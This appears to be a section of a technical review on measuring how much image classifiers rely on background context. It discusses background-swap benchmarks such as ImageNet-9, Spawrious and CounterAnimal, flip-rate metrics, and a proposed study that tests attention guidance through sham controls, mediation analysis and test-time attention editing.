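ImageNet-9 includes images with removed backgrounds and images with replaced ones. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built it in *Noise or Signal* by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They used an algorithm called GrabCut to find the object within its bounding box, so nobody had to draw outlines, and discarded bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs of the nine classes. Guessing would give 11.1%.

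| Variant | Object | Background | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | Always from the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
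| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |

Blacking out the background lowers this network's score by 12 points. A high score on such images shows that a network can recognise the object without its surroundings. A low score is harder to interpret, because the background may have been useful, the cut-out may have lost part of the object, or the network may perform poorly on images with large black areas. Black can also act as a cue, since a wildlife classifier might treat it as a sign of night.

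To avoid such a large change in the input, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, fill the hidden region with noise that matches the image:

$$x_{\text{masked}} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot (\sigma_x\,\varepsilon + \mu_x)$$

Here $m$ is 1 where the image stays visible, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the image's pixels. Because these values include the original background, the noise behind an animal in snow will be brighter than the noise behind one in a forest. This weakens the test of context, since a network that uses brightness as a shortcut would still have part of that shortcut available. Taking the mean and standard deviation from the whole dataset would fix this.

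Blurring also removes only part of the context. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy with blurred backgrounds fell between the Only-FG and Mixed-Same scores, because a blurred background still correlates with the class. Shuffling the background pixels, as Viviano and colleagues did in training, destroys shapes and textures but keeps the colours, so a lake remains mostly blue.

Cropping an image to the object's bounding box removes more of the context, along with any competing objects. In Borji's study on ObjectNet, accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% with the whole scene to 70.3% with the cropped box. Removing everything outside the object's outline generally improved accuracy further.

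### Context swapped

Replacing the background tests whether a model resists the wrong context. The usual score on ImageNet-9 is the background gap:

$$\text{BG-GAP} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

The background gap is the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which both consist of composite images. For the ResNet-50 in the table, the gap is 14.3 points. Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would give 20.7 points, because it would also include the 6.4 points the model loses between Original and Mixed-Same, where the new background still fits the class.

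Aniraj and colleagues used this score to test iFAM, their two-stage model with hard masks, with a single foreground part. The gap is 2.4 points for iFAM (93.5 − 91.1) and 6.0 points for an ordinary DINOv2 ViT-B (93.1 − 87.1). The first row of the table comes from Xiao and colleagues, and the rest come from Aniraj and colleagues.

| Model | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
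| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 98.1% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.3% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 |
| iFAM (ViT-B) | 97.5% | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 |

The 3.6-point difference between iFAM and DINOv2 ViT-B is well beyond sampling error with 4,050 test images. Almost all of it comes from Mixed-Rand, where iFAM is 4 points better. The two models are nearly equal on Mixed-Same. This fits the causal reading, although iFAM has a second transformer that the plain model lacks.

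The gap needs to be read together with the accuracies, because a model that guessed at random would have a gap of zero. The ResNet-50 from 2020 and DINOv2 ViT-B have the same gap, but DINOv2 is almost 11 points more accurate on both kinds of composite.

The gap also slightly understates the effect of a wrong background. If Mixed-Rand draws backgrounds equally from the nine classes, one in nine matches the object's class. The expected loss from a background of another class is then 9/8 of the gap, or 6.75 points for DINOv2 ViT-B and 2.7 for iFAM.

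Waterbirds and the object-focus score of Hesse and colleagues also rely on objects cut out with segmentation masks. Because the object's pixels stay the same, a changed answer must come from the new background or from how the object fits into it. The main weakness of this method is that lighting and scale often don't match, and some scenes are absurd. A model that fails on a fish pasted onto a carpet may still recognise a fish in an unusual river.

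### Painted backgrounds

Generative models can produce more natural-looking scenes around an object. In *Learning Object Focused Attention*, Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025) used Stable Diffusion to repaint the backgrounds of the 5,000 test images in COCO, a collection labelled with 80 kinds of object. They made five versions of each image, set in an ocean, desert, forest, meadow and beach, and left the object area unaltered. This gave 25,000 images. They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP) because one image can contain several kinds of object.

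A training penalty tested on these images pushes each object patch to attend equally to patches of the same kind of object and not to any others. Three ordinary vision transformers, which differed in size or pretraining, lost 7.0, 9.3 and 6.9 points of mAP on the repainted images. When trained with the penalty, the same models lost 2.2, 2.2 and 3.0 points.

This is good evidence that attention on the object improves generalisation, but it concerns attention between patches, whereas most overlap scores use CLS maps. The experiment had no control with uninformative masks, so some of the gain might come from the extra training signal. The repainted images also probably keep more context than they seem to. If a keyboard and a mouse both lie inside the masks, for example, each can still help a model recognise the other.

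(Trivedy and colleagues also cut whole images into a grid and shuffled the pieces. An ordinary transformer's score hardly dropped, while the model with the penalty did much worse. This shuffling breaks up the object as well as the scene, so it measures reliance on the arrangement of an object's parts, not on context.)

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) built a larger set, COVAR, in *Concept Regions Matter*. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach and a kitchen. They then varied viewpoint, scale, position and other properties to expand these 33,000 images to 396,000. A CLIP ViT-B/16, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the 33,000 images than on the originals. Accuracy fell by more than 50 points for three classes and barely fell for three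 others.

Neither set includes an equivalent of Mixed-Same, in which the generator would repaint the usual kind of scene. Without one, researchers cannot separate the effect of the new context from the effect of repainting. This matters more for COVAR, because an editing model that redraws the picture may also alter the object. A generator can also add objects that nobody asked for, such as a boat on the ocean.

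### The flip rate

Average accuracy can stay the same even if the background changes many individual answers. The flip rate counts these changes. Take $n$ objects, each on a background $b_i$ and again on a different background $b'_i$, and let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted label:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(o_i, b_i) \neq \hat{y}(o_i, b'_i)\right]$$

Suppose a test like Waterbirds has 100 birds, half of each type on water and half on land, and someone switches every background. The new images have the same mixture of birds and backgrounds as the old ones. Two models might respond like this:

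| Number of birds | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on both backgrounds | 80 | 65 |
| Right only on the usual background | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong on both backgrounds | 20 | 5 |
| Average accuracy, before and after | 80% | 80% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 30% |

Model B is right on 95% of birds on their usual background and 65% of birds on the other one. Half the birds start on their usual background, so its average accuracy is 80% both before and after the switch. Only the flip rate (or accuracy split by group) shows that it relies on the background.

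There is a simple relationship between the flip rate and the difference in accuracy. Let $r$ be the share of images that go from right to wrong, $w$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $v$ the share that go from one wrong label to another. Then

$$\text{difference in accuracy} = r - w, \qquad \text{flip rate} = r + w + v$$

The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the difference in accuracy. It also can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because when two labels differ, at least one must be wrong. If the ImageNet-9 composites are paired by object, DINOv2 ViT-B's flip rate must be between 6.0% and 6.9 + 12.9 = 19.8%, and iFAM's between 2.4% and 6.5 + 8.9 = 15.4%. These ranges overlap, so iFAM could have the higher flip rate despite its smaller difference in accuracy.

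Computing the rate requires matched images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images only if they contain the same cut-out object in the same place. It also uses Only-FG images, which remove the cue more strictly.

A flip rate needs a baseline too, because even replacing a background with another of the same class, such as one pasture with another, will change some answers. If random backgrounds flip 12% of labels and backgrounds of the same class flip 5%, only the 7-point difference suggests that the model relies on the background's class. It also helps to record whether the new label is the class that usually goes with the new background.

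In a worst-case test, Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made it classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. The 87.5% comes from searching many backgrounds for each object, so it doesn't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

### Absent and misleading context

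A test with no background and a test with the wrong background ask different things of a model. Without a background, the model has to recognise the object with less evidence. With a wrong background, it has to give the object more weight than evidence for another class. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of ImageNet-9, and the results show how much this matters:

| Training images | Black background | Random background | Next class's background |
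| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects on black | 84.2% | 35.9% | 33.0% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 74.9% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Ordinary photographs | 63.2% | 53.6% | 48.8% |

Of the three networks, the one trained on black backgrounds performs best when the background is absent and worst when it is misleading. Its training images contained no scenes, so nothing in its training taught it to ignore them. Researchers who tested only on blanked images would choose the model that fails most often on real scenes.

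This also matters for systems that remove the background before classifying. A classifier trained only on clean cut-outs might do badly when the mask leaves in some of the background, so its developers should also test it with imperfect masks.

A model can have a background gap even if it was trained without backgrounds to learn from. The network trained on black backgrounds scored 47.6% on Mixed-Same, almost 12 points more than on Mixed-Rand. Perhaps its cut-out objects included traces of their surroundings, or perhaps backgrounds of the right class look more like the objects. The gap can also be negative. A network trained on Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from the next class, scored 53.3% on Mixed-Rand but 48.5% on Mixed-Same. It had learned to associate each background with a different class, so a negative gap isn't a sign of extra robustness.

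### Spawrious

*Spawrious* replaces the context of a whole class instead of a single image. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six settings, with prompts that also varied the dog's fur, its pose and the time of day. They then captioned the images with another model and kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog".

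There are two types of correlation, each with easy, medium and hard versions. In a one-to-one (O2O) correlation, each breed has its own usual background. In a many-to-many (M2M) correlation, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. The hard versions work like this:

| Breed | O2O: training | O2O: test | M2M: training | M2M: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulldog | Jungle, some beach | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
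| Dachshund | Mountain, some beach | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow, some beach | Desert | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert, some beach | Jungle | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |

In O2O, the background is a beach in 3% of each breed's images in one half of the training data and 13% in the other. A rule that used only the background would be right on about 94% of the O2O training images. In M2M it would be right on only 50%, because a background such as snow narrows the answer to two breeds and the model must use the dog's appearance to choose between them. At test time, the rule would be wrong on every image in both versions, because each breed appears on backgrounds that were paired with other breeds in training.

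The M2M shortcut is less informative than the O2O one, but nothing in the training data contradicts it, whereas the beach images in O2O show all four breeds in the same setting. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 71.3% on O2O Hard and 58.7% on M2M Hard, and the best of the six methods that Lynch and colleagues tried reached 80.4% and 68.9%. All of them scored 98–99% on familiar combinations of breed and background. The errors tended to follow the background. On O2O Hard, for example, the network's most common mistake was to label dachshunds in the snow as labradors.

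The original metric is average accuracy. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) added worst-group accuracy for later comparisons, and the recent results of Rammohan and colleagues on the hard versions show how far the two can differ:

| Model | O2O: average | O2O: worst group | M2M: average | M2M: worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, ordinary readout | 87.8% | 77.7% | 79.7% | 52.4% |
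| DINOv2 ViT-G, DFR | 95.7% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 73.9% |
| iFAM, four parts | 92.0% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 71.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L, compared with phrases | 89.8% | 82.0% | 92.4% | 82.1% |

Giving the same OpenCLIP model an attention-guided crop produces the highest M2M average in their comparison, 94.0%. OpenCLIP does well on M2M partly because it wasn't trained on Spawrious, so it can't learn the planted correlation. Its score measures how well it recognises dogs in various places, but not whether it would resist a shortcut in its training data.

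Spawrious can show that a training correlation misleads a model, but not how the background affects the prediction for a given dog, because no dog appears in two settings. The generator might also render labradors differently in snow and in a desert, and a caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm the breed.

### Context that differs naturally

Real photographs avoid artificial joins and generated scenes, but they give the researcher less control over the object. MetaShift sorts photographs by tags that describe what else is in the picture. For MetaShift Animals, Rammohan and colleagues took eight classes and made sure that no tag appeared in both the training and the test images of a class. Photographs of giraffes, for instance, have tags such as "tree", "man" and "dirt" in the training set and "ground", "wall" and "rock" in the test set.

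The main metric is worst-class accuracy. DFR on ViT-G has the highest in the comparison, 76.6%, with an average accuracy of 91.4%. OpenCLIP with an attention-guided crop has a similar average, 89.7%, but reaches only 54.7% on its worst class. The test shows whether a model still works when the surroundings change. But different tags don't guarantee different backgrounds, since "dirt" and "ground" could describe the same patch of earth. Comparing how the training and test backgrounds look would show how large the shift is.

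Different tasks are also called MetaShift. iFAM with four parts has a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on the cats and dogs task in its own paper, but 72.1% on the version that Rammohan and colleagues used. Only the second version reverses the backgrounds of both animals, so scores from the two shouldn't be ranked together.

CounterAnimal is a dataset for testing whether models such as CLIP rely on natural shortcuts. Wang, Lin and colleagues built it for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) because researchers had usually chosen test images using the errors of ImageNet models. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains iNaturalist photographs of 45 kinds of animal, grouped by whether the background is common or uncommon for that animal. A polar bear on grass, for example, belongs in the uncommon group. The metric is the drop in accuracy from the common group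 to the uncommon group.

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with various backbones and training data had learned these shortcuts, which had little influence on ImageNet models. Larger models and better training data helped. But the comparison with ImageNet models isn't neutral. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the division into groups depends on CLIP's accuracy, so the backgrounds were selected partly because CLIP is less accurate on them.

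They also doubt that the drop measures reliance on the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassifies 32.1% of the common group and 46.6% of the uncommon group, a difference of 14.5 points. They attribute only 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, to the background, and many of the other errors are confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The background errors account for at most about a tenth of the difference, whether these percentages refer to errors or to all images.

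This argument relies on an attribution map, though. The method hides groups of similar patches from the network and records how much the score falls. It counts an error as background-driven if the resulting map overlaps more with the background than with the animal. As with other attribution maps, a map that falls on the animal doesn't rule out an influence from the background.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on such a map. It compares CLIP models with and without OCCAM, a method that masks the background before classification. For two large models, the drop stayed at around 10% and 6% with or without OCCAM, so something other than the background must explain much of it, such as animals that are smaller, partly hidden or in a different pose.

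The animals' appearance can also change with the setting. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) divides CounterAnimal into tasks such as telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. Each class has one background in training, and the backgrounds are swapped at test time. But ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so a model trained on ptarmigans in snow may be tested on birds of a different colour as well as a new background. This breaks the dependence argument's condition that the objects look the same in both settings. Matching the photographs by season or plumage would help.

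Wildlife cameras provide the most realistic version of this test. Each camera stays fixed, so each location has its own background, and researchers can test a model on locations left out of training. They usually measure accuracy or error at these locations. In the study by Beery and colleagues, the error rate more than doubled at new locations, and ALIGN barely improved on ordinary training.

A new location also brings different lighting, camera heights and species. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of deer and 60% of foxes right at every site. If deer make up 80% of the animals at the old sites and 30% at the new ones, its accuracy falls from 84% to 69%, although the background has no effect. Weighting the two species equally would give 75% at both the old and new sites. Fixed cameras also take pictures with no animal in view. Running the classifier on these pictures shows which species it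 associates with a location, and the pictures could also serve as realistic backgrounds for swaps.

### Threats to validity

Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the smaller ImageNet-9 training set, it scored 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the drop from Original to Mixed-Rand is already present in Mixed-Same, where the background's class is unchanged. Comparing composites only with other composites reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a background from the same class may match the object's lighting better and make the edges less visible.

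Tests meant to show only the background can still reveal the object through its outline. The silhouette of a bird still looks like a bird, and the ResNet-50 in the first table scored 55.8% with a black silhouette but 34.0% with a black box. Even a box reveals the object's size and proportions. A network trained only on objects against black got about 23% of the background-only images right, twice the rate of guessing, probably by using the box. Researchers can cover the whole box and use such a network to estimate how much the box reveals. Xiao and colleagues point out that a generative model used to fill the hole might put the object back, such as an insect on a flower.

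Models that favour the middle of the image have an advantage when objects are centred, as iFAM's decline on off-centre birds suggests. Researchers can correct for this by placing each object at a random position when making the composites. With real photographs, they can report accuracy by the object's distance from the centre and compare any attention-based method with a fixed central crop.

A model pretrained on a large web collection may have already seen the test images or very similar ones, and this is hard to rule out. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removes training images that resemble a test set until the rest are no more similar to it than ImageNet's training images. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy fell by 11% of its previous value on ImageNet-Sketch and 6% on ImageNet-R, the two largest declines. Similarity to the test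 images therefore explains some, but not most, of CLIP's performance.

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model. It is cheaper to photograph new objects and backgrounds after the model's training data has been collected. Generated images are only a partial solution, because the generator may have been trained on the same pictures as the classifier. Stable Diffusion and the OpenCLIP model in the Spawrious comparison were both trained on the LAION web collections, which could make the generated dogs unusually easy for OpenCLIP to classify.

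Models that score near the ceiling are hard to tell apart. On Original ImageNet-9, DINOv2 ViT-B and iFAM differ by only 0.6 points, and a strong model can classify nearly every clear object correctly even if the background influences it considerably. It helps to use harder backgrounds, as in Mixed-Next or the worst-case search, and to record the model's confidence as well as its label. If the probability of "bird" falls from 0.99 to 0.55 when land replaces water, accuracy and the flip rate don't change, but the log-odds of "bird" fall from 4.6 to 0.2.

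## A study that could settle the question

Most studies of attention on the object cannot show that it causes better generalisation. Chefer and colleagues had no control with uninformative masks, and Hong and colleagues tested one only on familiar images. Comparisons of pretrained models tend to include too few models, or too many closely related ones.

A three-part study could fill these gaps by comparing many pretrained models, training one model in several ways, and editing attention in trained models. Researchers have already used most of the designs it needs, though not together and not always on image classifiers.

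### Comparing many pretrained models

This part tests whether overlap predicts robustness across models. For each pretrained vision transformer, the researchers would:

1. Freeze the backbone and train the same kind of linear readout on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs.
2. Measure overlap on other ordinary photographs, using both the last-layer CLS attention map (averaged over heads) and an occlusion map. The score is the mass inside the object's outline, divided by the share of the image that the outline covers.
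3. Measure accuracy with the background absent (filled with noise) and misleading (from a random class).
4. Do the same with wildlife cameras, measuring overlap at the old locations and accuracy at new ones.

Overlap should be measured only on familiar images, because someone choosing a model has only those before deployment. An unfamiliar background could also disturb both the attention map and the model's answer, which would make overlap look more predictive than it is.

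The analysis has to control for accuracy on familiar images. Write $x$ for overlap, $y$ for OOD accuracy and $z$ for familiar accuracy. The partial correlation is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose overlap correlates at 0.5 with both accuracies, and the two accuracies correlate at 0.8. The partial correlation is then 0.1/0.52, or about 0.19, so general quality explains most of the apparent link. If attention on the object makes a model better everywhere, this control can also remove part of its real benefit, so the researchers should report the result with and without the control.

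A partial correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable minimum for overlap to be useful in choosing a model. To detect it with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the study needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.3)}\right)^2 + 3 = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.3095}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 85$$

independent models. Each control variable adds one more, so controlling for familiar accuracy and model size brings the number to 87. Two maps and three tests also give six correlations. Treating all six as main results, with the significance level divided by six, would take about 130 models before any controls. It is cheaper to name one main result in advance, such as CLS attention against accuracy on misleading backgrounds.

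The harder requirement is that the models be independent. Models from one family share an architecture, a training objective and often the training images, so they also share any quirks these produce. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) transferred only the attention patterns of 20 pretrained transformers to new networks. This helped for seven families and hurt for four, and the direction of the effect was the same for every model size within a family. The 20 models therefore gave closer to 11 independent results.

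If there are $m$ models per family, and two relatives correlate at $\rho_x$ in overlap and $\rho_y$ in robustness, the required number becomes roughly

$$85\,\big[1 + (m - 1)\,\rho_x \rho_y\big]$$

With five models per family and both correlations at 0.7, the study would need 252 models from about 50 families, and there probably aren't 50 truly separate families. With one model from each of 20 families, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.59 or stronger.

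Controlling for model family would compare models only with others in the same family, which would remove the effect of their shared training recipe. But overlap and size are often correlated within a family, as in DINOv2, so little variation in overlap would remain after also controlling for size. A weak result from this analysis would therefore be inconclusive.

### Training one model in five ways

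The training experiment starts every run from the same pretrained model, so differences between model families cannot explain its results. A DINOv2 ViT-B learning to name 200 bird species is a good choice because it has room to improve. When Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned this model without masks, its accuracy on new backgrounds was 20 points lower than with early masking.

The researchers would paste the birds onto scenes at random positions to make two versions of the training set. In one, 95% of each species' images would have its usual kind of background. In the other, backgrounds would be unrelated to species. The main measure would be accuracy on unusual backgrounds.

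| Arm | Training images | Attention penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | Unchanged | None |
| Correct guidance | Unchanged | Uses the image's own mask |
| Sham guidance | Unchanged | Uses another image's mask |
| Early masking | Background removed | None |
| Random backgrounds | A new random background each time | None |

For image $i$, let $a_{ij}$ be the share of CLS attention on patch $j$, and let $B_k$ be the patches that the bird covers in image $k$. Both guided arms use the loss

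$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\left(1 - \sum_{j \in B_{\pi(i)}} a_{ij}\right)$$

Correct guidance uses $\pi(i) = i$, while sham guidance sets $\pi$ to a random shuffle of the images. Everything else stays the same, including the masks' shapes and sizes, so any advantage of correct guidance must come from matching each mask to its own image.

This control works only because the birds are placed at random. If every bird were centred, another bird's mask would cover much of the correct area, and the sham would be a weaker version of the real treatment.

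Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, show why a sham is necessary. They studied two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to answer questions about images by relying on regions that people consider relevant. The test set, VQA-CPv2, has different common answers from the training set, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. They repeated the training with irrelevant regions (the human importance scores inverted) and with random ones:

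| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

None of the differences between kinds of region was statistically significant. The human regions did improve localisation somewhat, with a larger share of the correct answers drawing on a relevant region. A penalty that ignored the image regions and pushed all answer scores towards zero reached 48.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model fit its training answers less closely. The shortcut was in the language, so the result doesn't show that guidance fails against shortcuts in the background. Without the sham, though, these gains would have looked like strong evidence that attention helps.

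Changing the training images can also help for reasons unrelated to the background. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) hid the regions that mattered most to a model's decision and trained it on the altered images. They report gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R with a CLIP model. Their method often hides part of the object, so the gain probably comes from learning to use more of the remaining evidence. Early masking and random backgrounds might bring some of the same general benefit by varying the training images, so the version without a planted correlation matters.

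When Viviano and colleagues left out the planted correlation, GradMask matched ordinary training on cardiomegaly (an AUC of 0.94 against 0.93), but ActDiff fell to 0.63 and varied widely between seeds. A penalty can therefore do harm when there is no shortcut to remove. To isolate the benefit that depends on the shortcut, subtract one advantage from the other:

$$\Delta = (\text{correct} - \text{sham})_{\text{planted}} - (\text{correct} - \text{sham})_{\text{not planted}}$$

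If correct guidance beats the sham by five points with the planted correlation and by one point without it, $\Delta$ is four points.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between repeated runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$, detecting a difference $\delta$ between two arms takes about $15.7\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$ seeds per arm, and detecting a $\Delta$ of the same size takes twice as many. With a standard deviation of 2 points and 20 seeds per arm, the study could detect a difference of about 1.8 points and a $\Delta$ of about 2.5 points. Running five arms on two training sets with 20 seeds each would take 200 training runs.

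*Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on spotting defective bottles. It tested mask guidance with and without synthetic training images, using four convolutional networks and five seeds. Guidance significantly improved localisation in four of the eight settings but did not significantly change classification. This is only weak evidence against a causal effect of attention on generalisation, because the test images resembled the training images and each seed held out only 9 to 18 defective images.

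The researchers should also check whether guidance has changed what the model uses. A network could satisfy the penalty by moving information about the water into the bird's patches, which would improve the attention map but little else. Occlusion maps and flip rates would help expose this because the penalty doesn't target them. Reversing the guidance would be another useful check. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that guidance on a version of Waterbirds could steer models towards either the bird or the background, although this didn't work on some images.

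### What mediation analysis adds

Suppose correct guidance beats the sham by five points. Random assignment to the arms shows that the correct masks caused the gain, but the penalty might have improved the bird features as well as moving attention. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the gain was due to the change in overlap, the *mediator*.

Let $a$ be 1 for correct guidance and 0 for the sham, $M(a)$ the overlap that results, and $Y(a, m)$ the accuracy under guidance $a$ with overlap $m$. Then

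$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))\big]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))\big]$$

and the two add up to the total. For example, suppose guidance raises overlap by 0.20, and runs within the same arm gain 1.5 points of accuracy for every extra 0.10 of overlap. The estimated indirect effect is 3 points, which leaves 2 of the 5 points as the direct effect.

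The difficulty is $Y(1, M(0))$, the accuracy of a model trained with correct masks whose overlap stayed where the sham would have left it. Nobody can observe such a model. The estimate therefore needs several assumptions:

- **No hidden common cause of overlap and accuracy.** The arms are random but overlap is not. A lucky seed might produce better features, which then improve both the map and the answers.
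- **No common cause that guidance itself changes.** If correct masks first improve the features, and the features then improve both overlap and accuracy, the 3 points above are too high.
- **Cross-world independence.** Accuracy under one kind of guidance, at a given overlap, must be independent of the overlap that the other kind would have produced. No experiment can test this, because each run receives only one kind.

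*CausalPrune* (2026), which applies mediation to vision-language models, states the last assumption and claims that it makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect even when both start from the untreated condition. This is not true in general. For example, if $M = a$ and $Y = a \times M$, with no randomness, the independence assumption holds trivially. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1, but changing only the treatment or only the mediator from 0 has no effect. Attention might work this way if looking at the bird helps only once the bird features have improved. The definitions above avoid the problem by measuring the indirect effect with guidance already in place.

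Guidance may also work through several mediators, such as overlap, confidence and the quality of the features. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes interventional effects, which add up without any assumption about which mediator affects which, though researchers still need to measure the common causes. *Causal Mediation Analysis with a Three-Dimensional Image Mediator* (2023) extends the analysis to mediators that are whole images rather than single scores.

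### Editing attention in finished models

The last part changes attention at test time, with all weights frozen, so nothing else about the model can improve. Let $s_j$ be 1 for patches on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The edit adds a bias to the attention scores:

$$A'_{\text{CLS},j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_{\text{CLS}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \beta s_j\right)$$

If the bird had a share $p$ of the attention, it now has

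$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{p\,e^{\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Setting $\beta = 2$ raises the share of attention on the object from 0.48 to 0.87. *Multimodal Vision Transformers with Forced Attention for Behavior Analysis* (2022) tried a similar mask-based bias inside the softmax, but trained the network with it.

The researchers would apply the edit to CLS in the last layer, then to CLS in every layer, and finally to all positions in every layer. If only the last version makes the model more robust, the background was probably reaching the prediction through the bird's own patches. As a control, they would apply the same bias using another image's mask. Rammohan and colleagues included a rougher control in their cropping experiment. With ViT-G as the embedding model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 94.4% with crops that ViT-S selected and 47.4% with randomly placed crops. However, they fitted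 a new readout for each kind of crop.

Aniraj and colleagues changed only the test images, which is closer to this design. When they removed the background at test time, their frozen ViT-B with an ordinary readout rose from 76.65% to 83.00% on new backgrounds but lost 1.5 points on familiar images. ConvNeXt-B gained only 2.6 points on new backgrounds and lost 10.5 on familiar images, so a sudden change to the input can itself hurt performance considerably, and an attention edit could do the same.

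Editing attention inside vision-language models has precedents. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) describes a test that swaps the attention maps for two points the model is generating, to see whether the points swap too. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares images before and after an editing model removes an object, and finds that only a few attention heads account for most of the effect, so it makes sense to edit heads one at a time as well as all together.

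A failed edit would be hard to interpret, because a network may be unable to use attention that it did not learn. When Qin and colleagues trained a standard network to imitate the attention of a small DINOv2 model, it scored 6.0% on ImageNet-A, compared with 9.2% without imitation. The cause was a mismatch in architecture. The network lacked a component that DINOv2 has, and once it was added, imitation improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet instead of reducing it. The quality of the attention maps didn't predict success, since DINOv2's maps located objects better than those of DeiT, a supervised family, but only DeiT's attention helped the standard network.

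Better-matched attention can help a lot. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) gave a new network the attention maps of a pretrained MAE model and let it learn everything else. The new network scored 48.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 32.0% for a network trained from scratch and 56.5% for the fine-tuned MAE model, so attention patterns accounted for about two-thirds of the gain from pretraining. But the transferred maps included attention between all positions, so the result doesn't show that attention on the object was the useful part.

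Transformers may also spread information about the object into background patches, as *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues. Moving attention off the background could then discard some information about the bird, and accuracy might fall even though the edit worked as intended.

The same models allow a cleaner version of mediation analysis. Take a bird on background $b$ and record every attention weight, $A(b)$. Then replace the background with $b'$, keep the bird in the same place, and run the network again with the recorded weights. With $Y$ for accuracy, the total change splits exactly:

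$$Y(b', A(b')) - Y(b, A(b)) = \underbrace{Y(b', A(b)) - Y(b, A(b))}_{\text{attention fixed}} + \underbrace{Y(b', A(b')) - Y(b', A(b))}_{\text{change in attention}}$$

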